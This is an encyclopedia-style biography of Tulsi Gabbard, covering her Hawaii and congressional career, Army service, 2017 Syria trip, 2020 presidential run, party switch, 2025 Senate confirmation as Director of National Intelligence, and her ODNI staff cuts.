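# Tulsi Gabbard: career from Hawaii politics and the Army to Director of National Intelligence

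## Hawaii politics, Army service and eight years in Congress, 2002–2021

Tulsi Gabbard is an American politician and Army Reserve officer who was born in American Samoa in 1981 and raised in Hawaii. She served as Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from February 12, 2025 to June 19, 2026. The DNI heads the intelligence community, the 18 US government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Congress created the post in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks, and the Senate must confirm each nominee. The DNI's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates and oversees the agencies. Their budgets total more than $100 billion, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tulsi Gabbard* (2025).

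Gabbard's political career began in 2002 and overlapped with her military career, which began in 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Meet Tulsi Gabbard, Democratic Presidential Candidate*.

| Office | Dates |
|---|---|
| Hawaii House of Representatives, 42nd district | November 5, 2002 – November 2, 2004 |
| Honolulu City Council, 6th district | January 2, 2011 – August 16, 2012 |
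| US House of Representatives, Hawaii's 2nd district | January 3, 2013 – January 3, 2021 |
| Vice chair, Democratic National Committee | January 22, 2013 – February 27 or 28, 2016 |
| Director of National Intelligence | February 12, 2025 – June 19, 2026 |

### State and city office

In 2002, at 21, Gabbard dropped out of Leeward Community College, where she was studying television production, to run for the state legislature. She won a four-way Democratic primary with 43% of the vote and the general election against Republican Alfonso Jimenez with 60.7%. At the time, she was the youngest person ever elected to Hawaii's legislature and the youngest woman ever elected to any state legislature.

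Her family was already well known in local politics. Her father, Mike Gabbard, had campaigned against same-sex marriage in the 1990s, and she had appeared in one of the campaign's television ads as a teenager. In 2004 he ran for Congress against Ed Case, the Democratic incumbent. When a Honolulu Magazine reporter emailed him about his religious ties, his daughter replied, according to *Leaked Documents Show Gabbard Family's Deep Ties To Sect Leader* (2026), from the local news site Civil Beat. She accused the reporter of acting for "homosexual extremist supporters of Ed Case." She later apologized for opposing same-sex marriage and announced her support for it.

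Gabbard lost her seat in the legislature in 2004 after volunteering to deploy to Iraq. She had enlisted in the Hawaii Army National Guard while in office and had already filed for reelection when she volunteered. Rida Cabanilla, who had filed to run against her, called on her to resign, arguing that nobody could represent the district from Iraq. The law allowed deployed legislators to keep their seats, but in August 2004 the Defense Department issued a directive that barred legislators on active duty from voting on bills or carrying out their other duties while deployed. Gabbard did not campaign, but state law kept her name on the ballot, and Cabanilla won the primary with 58% of the vote.

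Richard Burr, a former Republican senator, told this story at Gabbard's confirmation hearing as an example of putting country before career (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2025). His account fits the order of events, since she volunteered before the directive came.

She returned to politics in 2010, after a second deployment, and ran for a Honolulu City Council seat that Rod Tam was giving up to run for mayor. She led a ten-candidate nonpartisan primary with 26.8% and beat Sesnita Moepono in the November runoff. During the race, opponents accused her of using Stand Up For America, a tax-exempt charity her father had founded, to promote herself. The charity's website carried links to her campaign site and one of her press releases, though such charities may not endorse candidates. Gabbard called it an honest mistake by a volunteer and said she had not known.

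On the council, she proposed looser parking rules for food trucks. She also proposed Bill 54, which allowed city workers to confiscate belongings left on public property after giving 24 hours' notice. The council passed it over the objections of the American Civil Liberties Union and Occupy Hawai'i.

Gabbard had been on the council for about four months when she declared for Congress in May 2011. Mazie Hirono was leaving the 2nd district seat to run for the Senate, and the favorite in the six-way Democratic primary was Mufi Hannemann, a former mayor of Honolulu. Gabbard beat him with 55% of the vote. General elections in the district were less competitive. She won her first with 80.6% and took at least 77% in each of the next three. She became the first Hindu member of Congress and its first Samoan American voting member.

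### Army service

Gabbard enlisted in April 2003 and has said that the September 11 attacks were the reason. From July 2004 she served a 12-month tour with a medical company of the Hawaii Guard, based in Iraq at Logistical Support Area Anaconda, and she received the Combat Medical Badge. (In her Senate testimony she put the Iraq deployment in 2005. The difference may be no more than the time between call-up and arrival.)

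In March 2007 she completed an accelerated officer course at the Alabama Military Academy and was the first woman there to graduate top of her class. The Army commissioned her as a second lieutenant and assigned her to the Special Troops Battalion of the 29th Infantry Brigade as a military police officer. She led a military police platoon in Kuwait in 2008 and 2009, and became a major in October 2015, during her second term in the House.

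In June 2020 Gabbard transferred from the Guard to the Army Reserve and joined the California-based 351st Civil Affairs Command. Civil affairs soldiers handle the Army's dealings with local authorities and civilians. She was doing that work in the Horn of Africa, supporting a special operations mission, when the Army promoted her to lieutenant colonel on July 4, 2021. She then took command of a battalion in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and at the time of her Senate hearing she was leading a battalion with soldiers in Oklahoma, Missouri and Arkansas.

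None of Gabbard's posts in this period was an intelligence post. She told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that in uniform and in Congress she had been privy to highly classified intelligence and had learned the consequences of its failures. Burr added that the Defense Department had reviewed her security clearance at least five times and extended it each time. This is evidence that she had used intelligence and that the Army trusted her with it, but not that she had collected it, analyzed it or run an organization that does. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, reminded her that the law requires a DNI to have "extensive national security expertise," and whether a soldier and legislator meets that standard is open to argument.

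### The House record

In the House, Gabbard sat on the Armed Services Committee for all eight years, on Homeland Security in 2013 and 2014, on Foreign Affairs until 2019 and on Financial Services after that. Her closest contact with intelligence oversight came in her fourth term, on an Armed Services subcommittee that oversaw military intelligence and counterterrorism and held hearings on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence in military operations. She never served on the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA and the rest of the intelligence community. Even rank-and-file members of the intelligence committees have no access to the most sensitive programs, as a senator quoted in the Congressional Record pointed out.

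The bills she got into law dealt mostly with soldiers and their families. The Helping Heroes Fly Act, which she introduced in March 2013, sped up airport screening for severely wounded veterans; both chambers passed it unanimously and President Barack Obama signed it. Talia's Law, introduced in November 2015 and signed in December 2016, aimed to prevent child abuse and neglect on military bases. She and Hirono also sponsored the bill to award the Congressional Gold Medal to Filipino veterans of the Second World War.

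Part of Gabbard's work on the Armed Services Committee concerned Hawaii's exposure to North Korean missiles. She won several amendments to the 2017 defense bill on detecting missile threats to the islands, according to her office's *Protecting Our National Security Interests & Defense*.

Other proposals did not pass, including a 2017 bill for 100% clean energy by 2035 and a 2018 bill to require paper ballots. In September 2018 she and Walter Jones, a Republican from North Carolina, sponsored the No More Presidential Wars Act, which sought to reaffirm that the power to declare war belongs to Congress but also did not pass. The legislation she got enacted drew less attention than her bills on surveillance and on the NSA leaker Edward Snowden, her "present" vote on Donald Trump's first impeachment, and her run for president.

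### The break with the party committee

The Democratic National Committee unanimously elected Gabbard a vice chair less than three weeks after she entered Congress. In September 2015 she criticized the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, for limiting the number of presidential primary debates, and party officials reportedly asked her to stay away from the October debate in Las Vegas.

She resigned at the end of February 2016 to endorse Bernie Sanders, the Vermont senator running against Hillary Clinton, and accused Wasserman Schultz of favoring Clinton. She then started a petition to abolish superdelegates, the party figures who could vote for any nominee regardless of the primary results, and in July she gave the speech nominating Sanders at the party convention. Her quarrel at this stage was with the committee rather than the party, and later that summer she said she would vote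 for Clinton.

In *What 25,000 Secret Documents Reveal About Tulsi Gabbard And Her 'Guru'* (2026), Jon Swaine of The Washington Post described hundreds of leaked memos from 2011 to 2017 in which an unnamed speaker suggested bills, policies and television lines for Gabbard. A former member of the Science of Identity Foundation, the Hawaii religious group in which Gabbard grew up, alleged that the speaker was its founder, Chris Butler. Swaine found near-verbatim matches to the memos in 24 of 32 television interviews. However, the political memos generally do not identify the speaker, and Sunil Khemaney, a longtime adviser, attributed most of them to himself and other advisers, including Gabbard's father. The documents also cannot show whether any guidance continued after she left Congress. A statement on the foundation's behalf called the story anti-Hindu bigotry and the source a "malicious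 liar." Gabbard had told the newspaper in 2019 that Butler did not mentor her politically.

### Terrorist groups, regime change and Syria

Gabbard supported military action against al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) but opposed wars to overthrow governments, which she called regime change wars. She opposed them largely because she believed that when outside powers bring down a dictator, armed jihadist groups are best placed to take over. Citing Iraq and Libya, she argued that such wars end up strengthening the enemy that attacked the United States in 2001.

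Gabbard also claimed that the United States was already helping al-Qaeda in Syria, where a civil war against President Bashar al-Assad had been going on since 2011. She wrote in *Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard Returns From Syria with Renewed Calls* (2017) that this help came directly, through weapons and training for affiliated rebels, and indirectly, through Saudi Arabia, the Gulf states and Turkey.

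Her Stop Arming Terrorists Act would have barred the use of federal money to provide weapons, training, intelligence or cash to al-Qaeda, ISIS, any group working with them, or any country that supplied such groups. The Director of National Intelligence would have decided which groups and countries the ban covered, revised the list every six months and briefed Congress on it. Gabbard compared the bill to the Boland Amendment, which cut off funds for the CIA-backed Contras in Nicaragua in the 1980s.

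Gabbard's warning about who would replace Assad has held up better than her claim that the United States supported al-Qaeda. Assad fell in December 2024, and a group with roots in al-Qaeda took power, much as she had warned. The Obama administration aided rebels who wanted Assad gone, but it refused to attack his forces directly and held back from imposing a no-fly zone, as Jalonick (2017) reported for the Associated Press in *Congresswoman Gabbard makes unannounced trip to Syria*. At her 2025 hearing, Gabbard named two programs, the CIA's Timber Sycamore and a Pentagon training scheme that cost over half a billion dollars, and said that their fighters had worked with al-Qaeda's affiliate. Senator Mark Kelly objected that Russian and Syrian officials had made the same charge, and that she tended to repeat their information while discounting that of US agencies. Her claim depends largely on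 what counts as "working with" al-Qaeda in a war where alliances shifted, and the bill left that decision to the DNI.

Gabbard met Trump in November 2016 at the president-elect's request and warned him that a no-fly zone over Syria could bring the United States into direct conflict with Russia. Two months later she made an unannounced trip to Syria. Jalonick reported that House Speaker Paul Ryan's office had not been consulted and that the State Department, which was advising Americans against all travel to the country, was not involved.

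Dennis Kucinich, a former Ohio congressman, had invited Gabbard on the trip. A Cleveland community organization, the Arab American Community Center for Economic and Social Services (AACCESS-Ohio), sponsored it. Two brothers, Elie and Bassam Khawam, organized the visit and traveled with Gabbard and her husband, Abraham Williams. The House Ethics Committee approved the trip beforehand, but the itinerary it received was very different from the one she followed. It had her in Lebanon until January 18 and listed no meeting with Assad.

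The Honolulu Star-Advertiser and Civil Beat's *Gabbard Met Assad Twice For A Total Of Two Hours* (2017) both use her travel forms to set out what happened instead. Gabbard landed in Beirut at 7 p.m. on January 15. According to her spokeswoman, Erika Tsuji, Gabbard received an invitation from Assad on arrival, and within the hour she was at the Syrian embassy for visas. The next day, 45 minutes after reaching Damascus, she met Assad for an hour and a half. She then spent an hour with his wife, Asma, and another with Grand Mufti Ahmad Badreddin Hassoun, a state-appointed cleric who in 2011 had threatened Europe and America with suicide bombers if they attacked Syria. On January 18 she met the foreign minister for an hour and Assad again for 30 minutes, and on January 19 she spent 90 minutes with people listed on her forms as political opposition leaders. She also visited Aleppo, and over the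 week she met refugees, hospital patients, clergy, aid workers and the president and prime minister of Lebanon.

Much less is known about the conversations. Tsuji said that Gabbard and Assad discussed the return of refugees, sanctions, reconstruction and Assad's response to people who call him a war criminal. Tsuji also said that she carried no message from the Trump administration. Eight years later, Senator Martin Heinrich asked Gabbard whether she had pressed Assad on chemical weapons, torture and the killing of his citizens, and she said she had.

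On January 25, after returning from Syria, Gabbard explained why she had met Assad. She said she had not planned to see him but took the opportunity when it arose, because anyone who might help end the war was worth meeting. She argued that no viable peace agreement was possible without him in the conversation (Associated Press, *Hawaii Rep. Gabbard says she met Assad during Syria trip*, 2017).

Critics were not persuaded. In a Facebook post reproduced by Scripps News, Adam Kinzinger, a Republican congressman, called Assad a mass murderer and said that "disgusted" understated his reaction. Some critics thought the visit lent legitimacy to a leader who was accused of war crimes and with whose government Washington had cut relations, according to PBS's *Trump's pick for intel chief Tulsi Gabbard faces questions*. Others thought Assad had used her for propaganda, whether she knew it or not.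 Gabbard rejected the propaganda charge. "You do not make peace by only talking to friends and allies," she told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. She cited President Dwight Eisenhower, who met Nikita Khrushchev, and Patsy Mink, a Hawaii congresswoman who met Viet Cong and North Vietnamese leaders. Mink's is the closer precedent. Nancy Pelosi and John Kerry had also gone to Damascus while in Congress, but before the civil war.

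The trip's funding was a separate problem. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard says she will personally pay for Syria trip* reported that the Khawam brothers had once belonged to the Syrian Social Nationalist Party, which backed Assad. They said they had left the party, and Bassam Khawam denied that it had anything to do with the trip. Gabbard called the matter a distraction, announced that she would pay the costs herself, and repaid AACCESS-Ohio $8,894, according to Civil Beat's *Cost Of Gabbard's Trip To Syria And Lebanon* (2017). Her first filing left out the itinerary and who had originally paid, and she amended it two days later.

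At the 2025 hearing, Heinrich said that Bassam Khawam had personally paid for the trip. Gabbard said she had covered her own expenses, then agreed that she had done so by reimbursement afterwards. She said she did not know of the alleged party ties until after the trip, and that the brothers had "vehemently denied any associations with that group." Her account of their denial is hard to reconcile with what they told the newspaper in 2017, unless she meant current ties.

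Four people involved in the office's discussions told The Washington Post in January 2025 that Gabbard's meeting with Assad had surprised them, according to The New Republic. One former aide remembered hearing that it lasted about three hours, according to AlterNet's *'She lied to us'*, but the forms list two hours in total for both meetings. Neither figure is certain, because the aide was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier and the forms were Gabbard's own account.

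Alexa Henning, a spokeswoman for Trump's transition team, told the Star Herald that Gabbard had debriefed top US officials and congressional leaders when she came back. In 2025, Gabbard expressed shock that the intelligence community had shown no interest at the time, according to *Gabbard sheds light on Assad visit* (Colton, 2025). Both accounts can be true only if those top officials did not come from the intelligence agencies.

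The trip did not visibly hurt her with Hawaii's voters, who elected her to a fourth term in 2018 with 77.4% of the vote. In October 2019 she announced that she would not seek a fifth, citing her presidential campaign, and she left the House on January 3, 2021.

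## The 2020 presidential run, the change of party and the Senate confirmation

### The presidential campaign

Gabbard opened her campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination on February 2, 2019. She focused on the regime change wars she had opposed in Congress, which she blamed on "neolibs and neocons" in both parties. At the Detroit debate on July 31, she extended this criticism to Trump, saying he was supporting al-Qaeda. Senator Kelly read that line back to her in 2025, when she was Trump's nominee.

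Her best-known moment came the same night, when she attacked Kamala Harris, then a senator and a leading candidate, over Harris's record as a prosecutor and California's attorney general. Gabbard said Harris had jailed more than 1,500 people for marijuana offenses and then laughed when an interviewer asked if she had ever smoked it. She also accused Harris of blocking evidence that would have freed an innocent man from death row, and of keeping prisoners past their sentences as cheap labor. Harris replied that she had reformed the state's justice system, and after the debate called Gabbard an apologist for Assad.

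The charges had some basis but were overstated. The marijuana figure roughly matches state prison admissions in Harris's years as attorney general, but county prosecutors bring most of those cases. Harris's office had opposed new DNA tests for the death row prisoner, Kevin Cooper, but nobody has established that he is innocent. On prison labor, lawyers in her office argued in 2014 that wider early release would leave the state with fewer inmate firefighters. Harris said she had not known about the argument.

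In October 2019 Hillary Clinton said on a podcast that a woman then running in the Democratic primary was "the favorite of the Russians" and that someone was grooming her for a third-party run. Clinton did not name the woman, but her spokesman Nick Merrill answered "If the nesting doll fits" when asked whether she had meant Gabbard. Clinton also said that Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate in 2016, was "also" a "Russian asset," which implied that the Democratic candidate was one too. Early news reports said that Clinton had accused the Russians of the grooming, but Merrill later said that she had meant the Republicans.

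Gabbard called Clinton the "queen of warmongers," and Sanders and several other rivals for the nomination defended Gabbard. In January 2020 she sued Clinton for defamation, seeking $50 million. She dropped the suit that May, before any court ruled on the remark. She never ran as a third-party candidate.

The House impeached Trump for the first time on December 18, 2019, charging him with abusing his power by pressing Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden and with obstructing Congress's inquiry. Gabbard was the only member to vote "present" on both charges. She said she could not vote no because she believed Trump was guilty of wrongdoing, and could not vote yes because the removal of a president should not result from a partisan process. She proposed censure instead. Both charges passed by more than 30 votes.

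She won two delegates, both in American Samoa, where she was born. In the caucus there on March 3, 2020, she came second to Michael Bloomberg with 103 of the 351 votes. On March 19 she left the race and endorsed Biden, although Sanders, whom she had quit the party committee to support in 2016, was still running.

### From Democrat to Republican

Gabbard's positions began to change while she was still a Democratic member of Congress. In early 2019, when she apologized for her old views on gay rights, she cited her support for the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. In December 2020, in her last weeks in the House, she and Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced a bill to keep transgender women and girls out of female school sports. By April 2022 she was arguing that a Florida law restricting lessons on sexual orientation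 and gender identity up to third grade should extend through twelfth grade. She also moved toward Republican positions on abortion, guns and the environment.

After leaving Congress, she worked mostly in media. She hosted a podcast, appeared often on Fox News and filled in for its host Tucker Carlson in August 2022. She also spoke that February at the Conservative Political Action Conference, the main yearly gathering of the American right.

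On October 11, 2022, she announced that she was leaving the Democratic Party and became an independent. She said the party was controlled by an "elitist cabal of warmongers" and accused it of stoking anti-white racism, hostility to religion and contempt for the police, supporting open borders, and using the security agencies against political opponents. She also said it was dragging the country toward nuclear war. Unlike most of her other complaints, those about war would have fit her 2019 campaign.

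That autumn she campaigned for Republicans, including Don Bolduc, who lost his Senate race in New Hampshire, and Kari Lake, who lost the race for governor of Arizona. Fox News hired her as a contributor in November. She endorsed Trump on August 26, 2024, at a National Guard conference in Detroit, and presented him as the candidate who would treat war as a last resort. On October 22, at a Trump rally in North Carolina, she said she was joining the Republican Party.

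Gabbard continued to oppose regime change wars after she changed parties. On her podcast in 2022, she described the war in Ukraine as a "regime change war against Russia" that the United States and NATO were waging through a proxy. At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, she argued against the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt.

Gabbard did change her judgment of Trump's own use of force. When a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, she called it an act of war and said it would undermine national security. Five years later she told senators that she had lacked the full information, that "President Trump was right" and that the feared escalation had not happened. Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq within days of the strike, but no wider war followed.

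### The case for and against the nominee

Trump announced on November 13, 2024 that he had chosen Gabbard as DNI. In a statement reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Tulsi Gabbard confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2025), he praised her "fearless spirit" and claimed she had support in both parties. No Democrat voted to confirm her. Warner tried to delay the hearing because the committee did not yet have her questionnaire or a finished FBI background check, according to Mediaite's *Tulsi Gabbard Reassures GOP Senators by Backing Key Spying Tactic*. The hearing took place on January 30, 2025, after she had answered 247 questions in writing.

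Her supporters pointed first to her military service. Burr said he refused to question the qualifications of a woman who had worn the uniform for 22 years, and Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa who had also commanded a battalion, vouched for her character. Ted Budd of North Carolina argued that she more than met the legal standard because she had spent eight years on House national security committees and two decades in the Army, and had read intelligence in both jobs.

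Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, presented Gabbard's distance from the agencies as an advantage. He said conventional thinking had led to disaster in Libya and Egypt, and that ODNI could use some unconventional thinking. He also wanted an ally in shrinking the office. According to the committee's transcript, he complained that it had thousands of staff when it was meant to have dozens, or a few hundred, and Gabbard agreed to work with him on reducing its size.

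Her weak point as a nominee was that she had never worked in intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Tulsi Gabbard* (2025) asked about her experience leading and managing intelligence activities. She cited her use of intelligence in Congress and the Army, and information she had passed to her command from places like Somalia. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said he had sent her to meet people who collect intelligence, and they told him she was a quick study.

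Gabbard's military service did not win the support of every veteran in the Senate. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat who also served in combat, called her "wholly unqualified" in a statement from her office, *Duckworth Votes Against Confirming Tulsi Gabbard*. Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, said that the job depended on judgment and management and that she lacked both (Office of Senator Angus King, *Senator King Statement on Vote Against Tulsi Gabbard*, 2025).

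Kelly asked the most searching questions on Syria, which were about chemical weapons. Gabbard accepted that Assad had used them, but she had doubted the US finding that he was responsible for two attacks, at Khan Sheikhoun in 2017 and Douma in 2018. She said the evidence came from areas that al-Qaeda controlled and conflicted with the work of some international inspectors and of Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kelly said that Postol had appeared on the Russian state channel RT and had relied on a chemistry student with a record of defending Assad. Gabbard said she had not known either fact at the time.

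Kelly complained, as he had about her claims on al-Qaeda, that Gabbard was more skeptical of US agencies than of people sympathetic to Assad and Russia. He did not object to her seeking a second opinion. His criticism was fair, and serious for someone whose job would be weighing evidence. Gabbard answered that false intelligence about Iraqi weapons had taught her to ask hard questions before a war. But by 2025 she did not have to rely on US intelligence alone, because international investigators had blamed Assad's government in 2017 for the Khan Sheikhoun attack and in 2023 for the one in Douma.

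Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, concentrated on Ukraine. He read out a post Gabbard had written as the Russian invasion began in February 2022, saying the war could have been avoided if the Biden administration and NATO had acknowledged Russia's "legitimate security concerns" about Ukraine joining the alliance. Bennet said Russian state television had broadcast her comments. She told him he should also quote her criticism of Putin. She had already told Heinrich that "Putin started the war in Ukraine," and in her written answers she called RT a propaganda arm of the Russian state.

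Warner said that allies have no legal duty to share intelligence with the United States and might share less with a DNI who had excused their adversaries.

No evidence has emerged that Gabbard collaborated with Russian intelligence. Cotton called Clinton's "asset" remark a smear and said he had spent more than two hours reviewing Gabbard's latest FBI background check, which ran over 300 pages, and found it "clean as a whistle." He was her leading supporter on the committee, and a background check cannot rule out collaboration. Still, none of the Democrats who questioned her in public accused her of working for Moscow. Warner came closest when he said the man who paid for her 2024 trip to Rome had ties to someone under US sanctions. Cotton replied that the New York Times story on the trip had reported no sign of wrongdoing by her.

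### Edward Snowden

Snowden, an NSA contractor, took more than a million classified documents, gave some of them to journalists in 2013, and fled to Hong Kong and then Russia, where he later became a citizen. In 2020 Gabbard and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, introduced a nonbinding House resolution calling on the government to drop all charges against him.

She also introduced a stronger measure, the Protect Brave Whistleblowers Act. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, said at the hearing that it would have changed the Espionage Act so that people who revealed even top secret information could be prosecuted only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They could also have defended themselves in court by showing that they had exposed, for example, a gross waste of funds.

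The senators asked her more than a dozen questions about Snowden, according to The Intercept's *Tulsi Gabbard Refused to Back Down on Edward Snowden* (2025). She gave much the same answer each time, saying that he had broken the law, that she did not agree with all that he released or how he released it, and that he had exposed illegal and unconstitutional programs. She had once called him brave, and when asked whether he was, she would not repeat the word or take it back. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told her that intelligence officers regard Snowden as a traitor and wanted to hear her say so. She replied that she was focused on the future. Bennet repeatedly asked whether Snowden was a traitor, and she did not answer yes or no.

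Snowden himself had urged Gabbard to give in, writing in a post that day, "Tell them I harmed national security" (The Record, *Gabbard grilled over Snowden comments during Senate confirmation hearing*, 2025). Todd Young, an Indiana Republican and former Marine intelligence officer, said this might be a rare instance in which he agreed with Snowden.

Each side was partly right. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2015 and 2020 that the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records, which Snowden exposed, was unlawful. But King quoted a bipartisan 2016 House report that found most of what Snowden took had nothing to do with programs affecting individual privacy. Gabbard said she knew of the report's conclusions when she introduced her resolution but had not seen the classified version. The senators cared more about whose side she was on than about the legal meaning of "traitor." Prosecutors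 had charged Snowden with theft and offenses under the Espionage Act, not treason.

Gabbard did make the senators some promises about her conduct in office. When Collins asked if she would support a pardon or any clemency for Snowden, Gabbard said she would not advocate for any action related to him. Collins took this as a no. Gabbard also said that officials could not act as "vigilantes" with the nation's secrets, and she offered four steps to prevent another such leak: no illegal programs, tighter access to secrets, training in the legal ways to report wrongdoing, and a hotline to the DNI. She did not retract the 2020 resolution in these answers. When the committee asked in writing whether she still supported dropping the charges, she replied that the question belonged to the Justice Department.

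### Section 702

She did change her position on surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The same database also holds the messages and calls that Americans exchange with those foreigners. Officials can search it for an American's name or email address, and the argument about warrants is mostly about those searches.

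In the House, Gabbard voted against renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and in December 2020 she introduced the Protect Our Civil Liberties Act, which would have repealed it. She reversed her position in January 2025, after several Republican senators had lobbied her. In a statement published by Fox News, she called Section 702 a vital tool and said that Congress had made significant reforms since she left. The new position put her closer to those senators than to Trump, who had urged Republicans to "KILL FISA" a year earlier.

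Warner found that the timing undermined her explanation. Congress passed its latest reforms in April 2024, and in May Gabbard told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the new law had made a bad problem "many, many times worse." She almost certainly knew then about the reforms she credited the following January. Her position is partly defensible because the same law also widened the range of businesses that the government can compel to help with surveillance, and a critic could support the safeguards but oppose the expansion. But when Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, invited her to support removing that expansion, she said she would have to look into it. At the hearing she praised two of the safeguards: a ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target, which she had proposed in Congress, and a review of the FBI's searches for Americans.

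She kept one part of her old position, saying in her written answers that agencies should generally need a warrant before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, except in emergencies such as an imminent threat to life. She confirmed this to Wyden, but minutes later John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, pressed her on court rulings that no warrant is necessary. She said she knew of the rulings, that Congress would decide, and that she could better judge the practical side once in office. The 19th (2025) reported that her answers differed, and Warner said he was confused.

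The two answers are compatible, because a person can accept that the courts do not require warrants and still want Congress to require them. A federal judge in New York had ruled that warrants were required, in a decision made public that month. But Gabbard defended the idea to a senator who liked it and said nothing in its favor to one who did not.

Her promise to submit Section 702 certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probably mattered more to the Republicans. The DNI must submit them each year, or the collection stops. The committee asked in writing whether she would, and she answered only "yes." By Warner's estimate, Section 702 supplies about 60% of what goes into the president's daily intelligence briefing.

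### The votes

Republicans held nine of the committee's 17 seats, so one defection would have denied her its backing. The votes of Collins, Lankford and Young were in doubt, and each senator came to support her for a different reason.

Lankford was concerned about Section 702. He had said that a DNI who opposed the whole authority would shut down the country's intelligence gathering, but he accepted Gabbard's explanation that the reforms had addressed her objections, The Blaze reported. Gabbard had answered Collins's question about clemency and flatly denied ever knowingly meeting members of Hezbollah. On February 3, Collins said that Gabbard had addressed her concerns, News From The States reported.

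Young withheld his support until the day of the vote. He had left the hearing without the admission he wanted, so her answers there cannot fully explain his decision. In a statement quoted by Good Morning America (2025), he said he had sought "firm commitments" on national security. Barnes and Jimison of The New York Times noted that he cited written assurances and had spoken to Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

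Trump's supporters, including Elon Musk, also campaigned over the weekend to pressure doubtful senators into backing her, according to CFJC Today's *Tulsi Gabbard, Trump’s pick to oversee US spy agencies, clears Senate committee*. It is hard to say how much her promises and the campaign each contributed to the result, since both came within the same few days. The promises at least gave the three senators a reason they could state in public.

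The committee approved her 9 to 8 along party lines on February 4. The full Senate confirmed her 52 to 48 on February 12 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025), and she took the oath the same day. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who had led the Senate's Republicans until that January, was the only Republican to vote no. He cited her refusal to call Snowden a traitor (The Hill, *McConnell only Republican to vote against Gabbard*). He also said the country should not have to worry that a DNI with "a history of alarming lapses in judgment" had tainted the intelligence reaching the president (Louisville Public Media, 2025).

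## Priorities as Director of National Intelligence: staff cuts, AI tools and declassification

At her confirmation hearing, Gabbard agreed to help Cotton shrink ODNI, and the office lost hundreds of people in her first six months. On August 20, 2025, she announced a larger reorganization called ODNI 2.0. She said the office had become "bloated and inefficient" and that leaks and political bias were widespread in the intelligence community. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that Cotton backed the plan and Warner doubted it. The Fiscal Times' *Gabbard Announces Large Cuts to Intelligence Office Staff and Budget* (2025) quotes a report in which unnamed officials said Gabbard had told Trump she would be fine with being the last DNI, but her own review found that ODNI still had an important role.

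### ODNI 2.0, unit by unit

The plan closed, moved or shrank six units. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* put a yearly saving on four of them.

| Unit | Work | Claimed yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Foreign attempts to sway Americans | $7 million |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Cyberattacks | $10 million |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | $29 million |
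| National Intelligence University | Degrees for intelligence staff | $40 million |
| Strategic Futures Group | Long-range forecasts | None given |
| External Research Council | Outside advice to analysts | None given |

Congress had written at least three of these into law: the foreign influence center, the counterproliferation center and the university. A DNI cannot repeal a statute. That probably explains why ODNI spoke of "refocusing" the centers, although NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff* reported that Gabbard would dissolve them.

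ODNI called the foreign influence center redundant because two other parts of ODNI already did the work, including the National Intelligence Council (NIC), the senior analysts who write assessments for the whole intelligence community. Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, disagreed. He told Newsday that Gabbard was ending the center "in all but name," more than three years before it was legally due to expire at the end of 2028. Other agencies were also giving up this work. The Justice Department had disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence in February 2025.

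ODNI also accused the previous administration of using the center and its forerunners to justify censorship. Its main example was contact with Twitter, Facebook and Google shortly before Twitter removed a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, when Trump was president.

ODNI gave a similar reason for shrinking the cyber center, saying that NIC analysts already followed cyber threats and other agencies coordinated the response. Miller and Nickel report in *Gabbard to cut ODNI staff by nearly 50 percent* that the center had already lost several of its leaders that year. ODNI's argument is weaker than it looks for both centers, because following a threat is a different job from combining what 18 organizations know about it.

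ODNI argued for closing its counterproliferation and biosecurity center on the grounds that the NIC covered weapons of mass destruction and that global health was outside ODNI's mission. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave the DNI 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to close the center. But it kept counterproliferation and biosecurity among ODNI's duties and required the DNI to appoint an official to oversee them.

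ODNI considered the university's subject too narrow for a separate institution. The Secretary of War approved its transfer to the National Defense University on March 11, 2026, according to National Defense University's *National Intelligence College*. It became a college there on July 1, twelve days after Gabbard left office. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) supported the move but listed "many unanswered questions," including whether ODNI would still help pay for students, staff and research. The answer affects the claimed $40 million in savings, because taxpayers save nothing when costs move to the Defense Department.

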